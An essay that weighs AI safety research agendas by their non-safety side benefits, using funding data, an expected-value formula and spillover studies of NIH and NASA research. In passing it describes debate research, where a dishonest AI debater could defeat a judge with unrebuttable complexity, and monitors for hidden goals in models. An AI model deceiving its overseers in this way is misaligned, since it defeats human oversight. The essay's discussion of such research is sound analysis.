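# Judging AI safety research agendas by their spillover value if the safety payoff fails

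## Safety research, side benefits and the funder's question

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey from Arb Research, covers technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects" and sorts it into dozens of programmes. Proponents of some programmes also point to other uses, such as treatments for brain disease or tools for other scientists. Funders then have to decide how much those uses should count, since the research may well fail to make AI safer.

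A *safety agenda* is a research programme whose proponents explain how its results would make advanced AI less dangerous. One example is pragmatic interpretability. Interpretability is research into how a neural network computes its outputs internally, and the pragmatic version gives up on reverse-engineering the whole network. According to the *Shallow Review* website, the agenda's "theory of change" is that researchers apply simple tools to concrete problems, quickly develop monitors from this work, and use them to detect things like hidden goals in real models. Another agenda, debate, has AI systems argue against each other. The premise is that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, so people could get trustworthy work from systems they don't trust.

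An agenda's *safety payoff* is the reduction in risk from AI that it is meant to produce. Any other good the research does is a *side benefit*.

### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from roughly $570 million the year before, though some of the money appears twice because one funder passes it to another.

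Governments also fund safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund whose partners include foundations, AI companies, and Canadian and Australian government bodies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million and its first round at 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history built on a table of 323 dated events, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That looks doubtful, because the table has about $335 million in itemised grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving alone reports for 2025.

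AI companies mostly fund safety research by employing researchers and giving them computing power. Anthropic set out to track how it divides that power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Companies also fund outsiders, on a much smaller scale. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports a little over $5 million for 11 recipients.

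Much more funding may be coming. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving's staff, says dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can vet proposals. Recruiters have reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient Giving did approve one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. People who decide that quickly need rules of thumb, and an attractive one is that the research will do some good even if it doesn't improve safety.

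### Why a single agenda may fail

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Its founders describe their plan as a "portfolio of theory and empirics bets, all of which could fail", and say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the AI companies' mixture of methods could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will be enough, and that none of the methods definitely works at scale.

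Research on debate shows how an agenda can get stuck. Irving recalls experiments at OpenAI in which people argued over physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The team fixed one flaw in the procedure after another until it found one it couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side could find the error, which left the judge with a plausible case and no rebuttal. Irving says there is still no good solution.

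In other cases a simpler method works better. Sparse autoencoders are an interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, which researchers hoped would match human concepts. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these features helped to detect harmful requests, including ones that users had disguised in ways absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, about the simplest classifier one can train on a network's activity, did nearly perfectly, and the sparse autoencoders did worse. The team then gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

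An agenda can also run out of time or lose its backer. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, called it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. By the end of that year it had made informing policymakers and the public its new focus (MIRI, 2024). OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, promised the team 20% of the company's compute over four years, and disbanded it ten months later, after its leaders left. These cases don't establish a failure rate, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* points out that some research lines that seem to end are instead absorbed into mainstream practice. Still, a funder would be unwise to plan on any particular agenda succeeding.

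### The "default good" argument

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, November 2024) is a roadmap of ways neuroscience might help make AI safer, addressed partly to safety funders. In their summary of it, the team concede that neuroscience has historically moved far too slowly to affect AI development. But they say the same research would probably improve our understanding of the brain, and could lead to better treatments for neurological conditions and make experiments cheaper and faster. They call this a "default good" scenario, in which other fields benefit greatly even if the effect on AI safety is much smaller than hoped.

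That is hard to object to, but it doesn't tell a funder how much to pay for the side benefits. Suppose a foundation can afford either a brain-mapping project or a piece of pure theory with no use outside AI safety, and the theory has a slightly better chance of reducing the risk. The foundation would still have to decide whether the brain map's medical value makes up for its lower chance of success. Mineault's affiliation may also matter. He works for the Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience and longevity research, so what a safety funder would see as a side benefit is close to his employer's main business.

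### Kinds of side benefit

The side benefits described in the roadmap's summary are medical and scientific. Brain recordings and maps that researchers make to build safer AI could also help others study neurological disease.

Tools and datasets are more modest side benefits, and easier to check. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders but found them fairly helpful for debugging bad datasets. They used them to find that the harmful and harmless prompts in a training set differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a detector could have learned to use instead of the content. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on this sort of task with simple methods. So a good part of the benefit was probably available without the agenda.

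Some agendas lead to commercial products. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, and notes that interpretability in particular has split into companies such as Goodfire. From the start, the Alignment Project included venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions" as well as grants, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

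Safety research also trains people. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the two lead researchers on the negative result about sparse autoencoders did the work in MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. Their findings were bad news for the method, but they gained practice in testing such methods, which they can use on other agendas. Training is therefore less separate from safety than a medical result would be. Funders also pay for it directly. Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work.

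An awkward kind of side benefit is a *capability gain*, an improvement in what AI systems can do in general rather than in how safely they do it. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who work on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They want to make the outcome of training more predictable so that developers can steer models towards safer results. They will also test whether a change to the model's architecture can make training faster and improve performance. If it can, companies that train large models will want it, much as they wanted RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly). People disagree about whether to count such a gain as a benefit or a harm, because more capable AI might speed up medical progress and raise incomes but might also leave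 less time to make the next generation of systems safe.

### Four answers

One answer is to count side benefits in full. A cure is worth the same whether a medical charity or a safety fund paid for it, and a funder who leaves out such benefits undervalues the grant. This approach should suit governments, which are responsible for health and industry as well as safety. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, it argued in its press release that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, lack of trust, and would maintain Britain's "competitive edge".

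Others would use side benefits only to choose between agendas that look equally good for safety. They argue that if advanced AI could kill everyone, even a small difference in the chance of preventing that outweighs a great deal of medical progress. Coefficient Giving hasn't stated this as a rule, but its practice is consistent with it. It expects to keep turning down good proposals in favour of its most important bets. Its Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk from AI, as Manifund notes.

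A third group says funders should pay for the side benefit separately. Someone who wants a better test for Alzheimer's disease should fund the people best at developing one, who are unlikely to be the people with the best idea for making AI safe. A grant meant to fund both will probably get mediocre results on both. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, runs life sciences and "AI resilience" as separate programmes, which is compatible with this view.

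The most sceptical critics see wide usefulness as a warning sign. Techniques that are useful in many fields tend to make AI more capable in general, so the longer the list of side benefits, the harder a funder should look for a capability gain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some formal support for part of this argument, using an economic model in which a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed-share rules Gan tested, committing compute to safety before the safety technology is known has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. This is only one model, and it doesn't apply to a blood test or a brain map unless someone shows that these also make AI more capable. Critics are not alone in this worry, as Mineault and colleagues themselves prefer approaches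 that improve safety without "drastically increasing capability".

### The order of the judgement

These answers depend on different facts, so a funder can settle them in sequence. The funder should first calculate what the agenda is worth given that its safety aim may fail, because the tie-breaking view depends on how large the safety payoff is relative to everything else. The next step is to estimate the side benefits and subtract what would have happened without the agenda, which leaves its *spillover value*. The funder should then compare the cost of getting that value through the agenda with the cost of funding the same benefit directly. If direct funding is much cheaper, there is a strong case for buying the benefit separately.

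The funder next checks for capability gains, which can turn a benefit into a harm. An agenda that passes may still be safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary AI research, products or progress as safety work, so the funder has to look at what the researchers would do with the money. If the grant goes ahead, its terms should keep them working on safety even when the other aim is easier to publish or sell. Finally, the funder compares the grant with its others. An agenda that looks weak by itself may still be worth funding because it would fail for different reasons from the rest, or because a health funder is willing to pay part of the cost.

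## Calculating an agenda's value when its safety aim may fail

A safety grant either produces its safety payoff or doesn't, and its side benefits can arrive in both cases. To put a single number on the grant, a funder can multiply the worth of each outcome by its chance and add the results. This is the grant's expected value:

*V* = *p*(*S* + *aB*) + (1 − *p*)*bB* − *K*

- *p* is the chance of the safety payoff, and *S* is what that payoff is worth.
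- *B* is the worth of the side benefits, minus whatever would have happened without the grant.
- *a* is the chance that the side benefits arrive if the safety aim succeeds, and *b* is the chance that they arrive if it fails.
- *K* is the expected harm from capability gains. It stands outside both branches because faster AI progress can do harm whether or not the safety work succeeds.

The counterfactual matters for *p* too. If another foundation would have paid for the same work, the grant does little to raise the chance of a safety payoff, however good the research is.

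Collecting the terms that contain *B* gives

*V* = *pS* + [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]*B* − *K*

The term in square brackets is the overall chance that the side benefits arrive. If *a* and *b* are equal, it equals *a*, and the chance that the safety aim succeeds no longer affects it.

In the "default good" argument, side benefits are what remains if the safety aim fails, so a funder might count them only in that case, as (1 − *p*)*bB*. This hardly matters when the safety aim is unlikely to succeed. With *p* at 2%, *B* at 10 and both *a* and *b* at 60%, the side benefits are worth 5.88 in the failure case and 6 overall. If *p* were 50% instead, counting only the failure case would leave out half their value. A risk-neutral funder, who cares only about the average result, should count all of it, because a treatment for epilepsy is just as good if the safety research also works.

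*a* and *b* can differ. An interpretability tool good enough to find hidden goals in a language model would probably also be better at finding patterns in a biological model, so its side benefits are more likely if the safety aim succeeds. By contrast, a set of brain recordings is the same whether or not the safety aim succeeds.

### Reasons for failure

*b* is an average over different kinds of failure. If the idea behind the agenda is wrong, the remaining value depends largely on whether the side benefits rest on the same idea. Simpler methods matched or beat sparse autoencoders at debugging datasets and detecting harmful requests, so the tool also lost some of its spillover value. The spillover value of brain recordings is more secure, because neurologists can use them even if they never help anyone build a safer model.

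Research can also fail and leave almost nothing. In an exchange collected in *All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*, Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, gave his personal opinion that its research push of 2020 and 2021 was "absolutely the right bet" but "resulted in (essentially) nothing". MIRI had also kept its research closed by default, for fear of speeding up progress towards dangerous AI, so outsiders would have had trouble using any partial results.

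An agenda that fails because its results come too late loses less of its spillover value. Neuroscience may well be too slow to affect AI development, but patients will still want the treatments it produces. However, very capable AI might arrive first, turn out to be safe, and do the same biology in a few months. The grant would then have brought the treatments forward only a little, which lowers *B* itself.

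Sometimes a method works and nobody adopts it. Andrew Critch, a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), wrote in 2020 that lawmakers usually need some evidence that a safety measure is feasible before they can demand it. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years of research away rather than one. If that's right, an unused method may still improve safety later, and a funder shouldn't be too quick to call it a failure. In the meantime, it may have side benefits for users outside AI companies. A hospital, for example, might want a tool that AI companies ignore, unless they ignore it because it's clumsy to use.

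The danger may never have been real, in which case no safety research could have made anyone safer. Side benefits keep their value in this case, since life goes on much as before. The formula already includes this case, so giving side benefits extra credit as insurance against having been wrong about AI would count it twice. In a separate discussion of spending on AI safety, a commenter replying to Arepo similarly argues that if transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving this decade, the expected value already includes the loss from neglecting other causes in the remaining 90% of cases.

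If catastrophe comes anyway, *b* is close to zero. A blood test is no use to people who aren't alive to take it. (A catastrophe that most people survive would leave more behind, but the worry that motivates much of this funding is extinction.)

Here is how the average might be calculated for a brain-mapping project, using invented numbers. Every row except the last describes a case in which no catastrophe follows.

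| Why the safety aim failed | Share of failures | Chance that side benefits arrive | Contribution to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea was wrong | 40% | 55% | 22% |
| It came too late | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Nobody adopted it | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| The danger was never real | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Catastrophe came anyway | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% |

Suppose a more pessimistic funder thinks catastrophe makes up half of all failures and keeps the other reasons for failure in the same proportions to one another. Then *b* falls from 60% to about 32%. So the people most afraid of AI should care least about side benefits after failure, even before considering how highly they value the safety payoff.

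### Two agendas compared

The foundation in this example can afford either a brain-mapping project (Agenda A) or a piece of pure theory (Agenda B). For every $1 million, the brain map has a 2% chance of a safety payoff worth 1,000 points, where a point is an arbitrary unit of good. It also has a 60% chance of producing side benefits worth 10 points, whether or not the safety aim succeeds. The theory has a 3% chance of the same safety payoff and no side benefits. Capability gains need a separate estimate, but this example assumes that neither agenda produces any, so *K* is zero.

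Brain map: 0.02 × (1,000 + 0.6 × 10) + 0.98 × 0.6 × 10 = 20.12 + 5.88 = 26

Theory: 0.03 × 1,000 = 30

The theory wins by 4 points. For the brain map to catch up, 0.6 × *B* would have to equal 10, so its side benefits would have to be worth about 16.7 instead of 10. That isn't an outlandish change, given how rough such estimates are. But small changes in *p* do more:

| Brain map's chance of a safety payoff | Value of the safety part | Total value if *B* = 10 | *B* needed to match the theory |
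|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16 | 33.3 |
| 1.5% | 15 | 21 | 25 |
| 2% | 20 | 26 | 16.7 |
| 2.4% | 24 | 30 | 10 |
| 3% | 30 | 36 | 0 |

If a reviewer raises the brain map's estimated chance of achieving its safety aim from 2% to 3%, its value rises by 10 points, more than the 6 points from all its side benefits. If the reviewer thinks the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, the total ranges from 16 to 46 points, a spread five times as large as the side benefits.

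It is hard to tell a 2% chance of success from a 3% chance. Among 100 finished agendas of each kind, one would expect two and three successes, and luck could easily produce that difference. Sabien says that MIRI's estimates of whether projects will work out seem pretty well calibrated, meaning that projects given a 30% chance succeed about 30% of the time. But that is an insider's impression, and it is easier to judge whether a project will work out than whether it will lower the risk from AI.

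An hour spent estimating *p* will usually improve a funder's decision more than an hour spent estimating *B*, but funders should still consider side benefits. Uncertainty about *p* can even make side benefits more important to the choice, provided the foundation can't reduce it. A risk-neutral funder needs only a best guess for *p*, and if the evidence is weak, the best guesses for two agendas should be close together. Suppose the foundation trusts only half of the apparent gap and moves both estimates towards their average, to 2.25% for the brain map and 2.75% for the theory. The brain map is now worth 28.5 and the theory 27.5. The brain map is worth more whenever the foundation trusts less than 60% of the gap.

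The size of *S* matters just as much. The two agendas tie when *S* is 600 points, and the brain map is better when *S* is lower. If *S* is 100,000 points, the brain map's side benefits would have to be worth nearly 1,700 points to make up for one percentage point of *p*. Someone who counts side benefits in full and someone who uses them only to break ties may therefore agree on the formula but disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be.

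### Suspicious convergence

The comparison above gave the theory better odds of a safety payoff than the brain map. Proponents of an agenda often go further and suggest that it's among the best options for safety and also excellent for medicine or science. Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) gives reasons to distrust such claims. Lewis imagines a man called Oliver arguing that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is best for that too.

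Lewis pictures each option as a dot on a chart, with its score for one aim on each axis. If the aims are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud, and knowing how well the opera serves the arts doesn't help predict how well it serves welfare. He calls this no convergence. If the dots fall on a straight line, the best option for one aim is also the best for the other, which is strong convergence. Most pairs of aims show weak convergence, where the dots form an ellipse. An option that does very well on one aim will probably do well on the other, but it probably won't be the best.

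The best option for the arts is probably not the best for welfare, partly because of trade-offs. Among ordinary people, good runners tend to be good throwers, but elite athletes train for one or the other. The other reason is chance. Only one option is best for the arts, but many are nearly as good, and one of those is likely to have some other feature that puts it ahead on welfare. An earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015), gives the example of height in basketball. Height clearly helps, yet many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player and aren't in the NBA.

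Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on statistics, has calculated how often the same option ranks first on two measures when both sets of scores follow a bell curve. With ten options and a correlation of 0.25, this happens about 18% of the time, compared with 10% if the measures were unrelated. For a 50% chance, the correlation has to be about 0.78 with ten options and 0.91 with a hundred. With only two options, even a correlation of 0.25 gives a 58% chance that the same one is better on both measures. A funder therefore has little reason to be suspicious when one of two finished proposals looks better on both measures, but more reason when told that one agenda beats the whole field on both.

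Lewis says the same option is more likely to be best on both measures when there are few options, when the measures are closely correlated, or when a few options are vastly better than the rest. The last condition might well hold for research, where a handful of projects often produce most of the results.

He next argues that Eleanor should discount what Oliver tells her, because a double winner is unlikely, whereas opera lovers who talk themselves into things are common. She shouldn't ignore him, since he may be both biased and right. One sign of bias is that someone accepts an important new consideration and then changes nothing. For example, a neuroscientist might become convinced that AI could cause human extinction and decide that the best response is the neuroscience she was already doing. If safety had become her main reason, it would probably change which brains she records from or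 what she measures, because the best brain research for safety is unlikely to be the same as the best brain research for medicine. A funder should mostly discount her estimate of *p*, since she may know better than the funder what *B* is worth.

A commenter on the essay gives an example from AI, the claim that building enormous language models is good for capabilities and also the best thing for safety.

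One decent reply to Lewis concerns his example of veganism, which he doubted could be best for animals, the environment, health and taste all at once. A reader objected that a class of options can contain the winner on several measures even when no single option wins them all. Lewis agreed that his example didn't follow neatly from his argument, though he still found it surprising for a small class to keep coming top. "Neuroscience for AI safety" is also a class, so it could contain the best project for safety and the best project for medicine without any one project being both.

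A more damaging reply, at least to funders who want to use Lewis's point as a veto, is that they need the agenda with the highest total value, even if it isn't the best on both counts. Gwern notes that the best all-round candidate will rarely or never come top on any single trait. In the two-agenda example, a brain map with side benefits worth 20 would score 32 and beat the theory, despite being second-best for safety and perhaps far from the best for medicine. Lewis's argument counts against a proponent who claims that an agenda is the best for safety, but not against a grant that makes no such claim and has the highest total value.

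Lewis acknowledges that if an outcome is hard enough to estimate, a stand-in that correlates with it may be a better guide than a direct guess. One could then argue that nobody can estimate an agenda's effect on AI risk, so funders should back research that is producing visibly useful results elsewhere. That might be the best version of the case for side benefits, but it only works if usefulness elsewhere predicts safety better than direct estimates do, and better than other stand-ins such as the researchers' track record. Lewis complains that people who argue this way tend not to check whether it does.

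Another commenter, who ran a crowdfunding project called Let's Fund, concludes that each project should have one aim. The commenter cites the Tinbergen rule from economics, that a government needs at least as many policy instruments as it has targets. They say the essay led them to give crowdfunding a lower priority because it was trying to move money and do research at once. Their own climate figures fit this conclusion less well. They describe a trial in Uganda that paid farmers to conserve forest, which should help with both poverty and emissions, and put its cost at $0.46 per ton of carbon dioxide. Protecting Brazilian rainforest, their example of a programme to buy only the climate benefit, costs about $13 per ton. One trial and a national programme may not be comparable, but a project with mixed aims evidently doesn't have to be expensive.

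### Coal, gas and clean air

Replacing coal power with gas is a good test of all this, because researchers have estimated both the health and climate benefits. Lueken, Klima and colleagues (2016), in *The climate and health effects of a USA switch from coal to gas*, modelled a switch of every US coal plant to gas in 2016. Sulphur dioxide emissions would fall by more than 90% and nitrogen oxides by more than 60%, which would cut damage to health by $20–50 billion a year. The effect on the climate was much less clear. The power plants' contribution to warming could fall by as much as 50% or rise by 5%, depending on how efficient the new plants were and how much methane, a far stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, leaked before reaching them. The researchers explain in Scientific American's *The Other Reason to Shift away from Coal* that with leakage of around 3%, the switch would do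 little for the climate.

The Guardian reported a University of California estimate that the shift from coal to gas saved 26,610 American lives between 2005 and 2016, but the study compared only power plant emissions. The Allegheny Front cites separate research estimating that air pollution from gas extraction caused between 1,200 and 4,600 early deaths in the Appalachian basin from 2004 to 2016.

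The switch may be an excellent use of money for someone who cares about the total benefit, but it could be close to worthless for a climate funder with a fixed budget, and the health figures would make that easy to miss. Both benefits come from burning less coal, which makes this about as favourable a case for convergence as one could find, yet they differ enormously in size. The link between a brain map and safer AI is much looser.

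A side benefit can also raise *p* in the formula. Chris Malley of the Stockholm Environment Institute argues in *Air pollution is an effective and underused measure of … the Paris Agreement* (2025) that better air and health can motivate governments to do more about the climate. In AI safety, hospitals' demand for a tool might keep its developers in business until AI companies were ready to use it. Even a small rise in the brain map's chance of a safety payoff, from 2% to 2.4%, would be enough for it to match the theory. But a proponent who relies on this effect should be able to name who would adopt the safety method because of the side benefit. Otherwise, the side benefit only gives the proponent another reason to do what they already wanted to do.

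### Keeping the scores apart

A funder who does not trust any exchange rate between safety and other goods can compare research areas without one, as Critch does in a 2020 post. The post grew out of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a report he wrote with David Krueger that, according to CHAI's announcement (2020), relates 29 research directions to existential risk. Critch scores ten existing areas on several measures, each out of 10. "Helpfulness" is how much contributions to the area would help prevent AI risks comparable to human extinction. "Educational value" is how much a researcher who cares about those risks would gain from learning the area. "Neglect" is how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks the area needs.

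| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (modelling what people want) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding unwanted side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
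| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Educational value is an unusual side benefit because a better-trained researcher may go on to do safety work. Critch still scores it separately from helpfulness. If he added the two scores, accountability and agent foundations would both total 11, even though accountability ties for first place on helpfulness with 8 and agent foundations gets only 3. The scores also happen to fit Lewis's picture. The correlation between helpfulness and educational value is only about 0.11, and the area with the highest educational value is in the lower half for helpfulness.

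Preference learning, which many people regard as safety research, shows how far apart the scores for helpfulness and educational value can be. It includes methods such as RLHF, which train AI systems on human judgements. Critch gives it 1 for helpfulness because he expects companies to use it mainly to make products people want and advertisements they click on, and he thinks progress in the field will bring powerful systems into use sooner. He gives it 4 for educational value because machines that respect human preferences will need some way to represent them. Many safety researchers would reject the helpfulness score. Giving developers more control over what their systems are trying to do should make those systems less likely to do things nobody wants, which looks like a direct benefit.

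Critch calls his scores entirely subjective and says he made them with essentially no deference to other researchers. The scores also don't match the formula's terms exactly. Critch warns that his helpfulness scores don't assume people will use the research only for safety, so possible harms have already lowered them. His helpfulness score is therefore closer to *pS* − *K* than to *pS*, and a funder who subtracted *K* from it would count the harm twice.

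The neglect scores give some indication of what work would happen without a funder's support. Critch expected interpretability to become much less neglected by 2030, with its neglect score falling from 6 to 2, because companies would find that understanding their systems sped up product development. He added that he might lose some enthusiasm for the area if its work became mostly commercial or military. A funder would have a further reason to lose enthusiasm, since companies would then be willing to pay for many of the side benefits themselves.

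## Estimating side benefits and comparing them with direct funding

Economists have measured how often research turns out to be useful in fields it wasn't aimed at, and they find that it often does. The most detailed evidence covers grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) linked NIH grants to the papers they funded, and then to the company patents that cited those papers. This method let them count patents for any disease, including those outside a grant's purpose.

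An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents. An estimated 1.4 patents were in the disease area that funded the research and 2.2 were in other areas, but this split is only rough because the two figures add up to more than 2.7. One reason for the patents in other areas is that much NIH research is basic biology. For example, the National Cancer Institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps people working on tissue regeneration.

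Promising fields attract both grants and patents, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that grants lead to patents. To isolate the effect of funding, the team used the NIH's rule of scoring applications and funding them in order until the money runs out. Applications just above the cutoff are about as good as those just below it, so a research area with unusually many borderline applications above the cutoff gets a windfall unrelated to its promise. Areas with bigger windfalls later produced more patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about zero to 5.4 patents, but a method that doesn't rely on windfalls gives a similar estimate of 3.6.

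Public money might also have replaced research that companies would have done themselves. To check, the team counted all company patents on related subjects, including those that cited no NIH research. If companies had cut back by as much as the NIH spent, this total wouldn't have risen. In fact it rose slightly more than the number of patents that cited NIH work.

Energy research shows a similar pattern. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Because only some states add their own money to these grants, the researchers could compare firms that received different amounts. For every patent that grant recipients produced, other inventors produced three more, many in technologies quite different from the ones the department was trying to advance. About 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States.

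*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that government spending on defence research drew in private research spending instead of displacing it. The paper used data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on French firms. Defence budgets change for reasons that have little to do with how promising an industry is, so the paper used predicted changes in defence research spending to isolate the effect of government money.

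Grants lead to approved drugs much less often than to patents, though. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that $10 million in funding yields about 0.054 such patents. Each approved drug has about eight patents, so this implies one drug for every $1.5 billion. At that rate, a $1 million grant would produce about 1/1,500 of a drug on average. The claim that a brain map "could lead to new treatments" may be true even if the odds are this low.

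Research with a low chance of producing a drug can still be worth funding. A new drug brings in about $3.5 billion in sales over its lifetime, so $10 million of NIH money leads, on average, to roughly $23 million in drug sales. Sales don't measure health benefits, and companies have to pay for trials and manufacturing out of them.

### NASA's spinoffs

NASA shows how a funder can overstate its side benefits. Its budget fell as the Apollo moon programme ended, and Congress began asking how the spending benefited the economy. NASA hired a forecasting firm, Chase Econometrics, to estimate the return. In *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, Evans (1976) estimated it at 43% a year. He predicted that an extra $1 billion a year in NASA spending from 1975 to 1984 would make the US economy $23 billion larger by the end of that period, with lower inflation and 800,000 more jobs.

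Evans estimated how much productivity had grown each year beyond what extra workers and equipment could explain. He then looked for a statistical relationship between this growth and what NASA had spent on research a few years earlier. By his estimate, $1 billion spent in 1975 would add $4.26 billion to what the economy could produce in 1984, and the same amount in every later year. But he had only 15 years of data. His equation also implied that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity growth nearly six times as much as a dollar of other research, which is hard to believe because NASA spends most of its money building spacecraft.

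The following year, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, reviewed the study in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977). GAO called the study useful exploratory research but said it "did not prove convincingly" that the benefits were as large as stated. GAO also noted that Chase hadn't tried to evaluate how well NASA was meeting its own goals, such as exploring space.

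In a mid-1980s review, *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, Hertzfeld says that Chase tried about 60 versions of the equation and chose the one that seemed best. With so little data, at least one version was likely to show a large effect by chance. The result also depended more on how close the economy was to full capacity than on research spending. In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the work with longer and better data, and this time the effect of NASA's research was not statistically different from zero.

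Hertzfeld doesn't conclude that the research was worthless. NASA's research budget was about 0.25% of national output, less than the error in measuring that output, so even a real benefit would have been hard to detect with this method. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did no better when it estimated NASA's effect industry by industry. The estimate was positive in 3 industries, negative in 33 and indistinguishable from zero in 16.

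Other consultants studied individual inventions and found large benefits, partly because they picked successful ones. Mathematica estimated in 1975 that four technologies NASA had helped develop would bring $7 billion in benefits over ten years, more than twice NASA's 1975 budget, but it didn't calculate what the technologies had cost. Two years later Mathtech examined nine of NASA's more successful inventions and found benefits 3 to 340 times the costs. It counted the cost of getting each invention to market, but not the original research.

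By contrast, companies had put only 54 of NASA's 3,512 patents to commercial use, or about 1.5%. Hertzfeld thinks it fairer to count only the 197 inventions that companies had licensed without exclusive rights, which raises the rate to 27%. That seems reasonable for judging how well NASA's licensing worked. A funder predicting whether a new project will be useful should give more weight to the 1.5% figure, since it can't know in advance which inventions anyone will want. Even that figure may be too pessimistic, because NASA didn't choose what to patent on commercial grounds alone.

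People still argue for public research by listing its spinoffs. In a 2024 paper, the economist Dyevre mentions lithium batteries from the Department of Energy and vertical farming from NASA's attempts to grow plants in space, and notes that many people see such examples as cherry-picked.

Hertzfeld says many of the NASA studies reflected "the political expediency of showing 'good' returns". He also argues that there was never any reason to expect a government mission to pay for itself. If NASA's aim was to land on the moon, doing so should be enough. A safety funder could take the same view. When a proponent starts to emphasise the economic return, it's worth checking whether the safety case has weakened.

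### Limits of the averages

The recent studies are far more careful than Chase's, but a funder can't directly apply their averages to a proposal. The NIH has about 180 committees to review applications and a large drug industry ready to use the results. A new laboratory that maps brains for AI safety may have neither expert medical reviewers nor a company waiting for its data. The NIH's spillovers into other diseases also stay within medicine, whereas a safety agenda must first produce something that doctors or biologists can use.

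Grants also vary a lot around the average, and only about 43% of NIH grants are linked to any patent. Hertzfeld adds that the NASA studies measured the average return on past spending, when Congress needed to know what the next dollar would achieve. The NIH study comes closer to measuring that, because it uses the borderline applications that extra money would fund. But a safety foundation will receive a different set of applications than the NIH does.

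Direct funding has spillovers too, which is a more serious problem for proponents. If half the patents from an epilepsy grant are for other diseases, the grant produces twice as many patents as a count of its epilepsy patents would show. Anyone who credits a brain map with unexpected discoveries should also credit the epilepsy grant with its own. None of these studies makes the comparison a funder needs, between a grant and the best alternative use of the same money.

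### Paying for the side benefit directly

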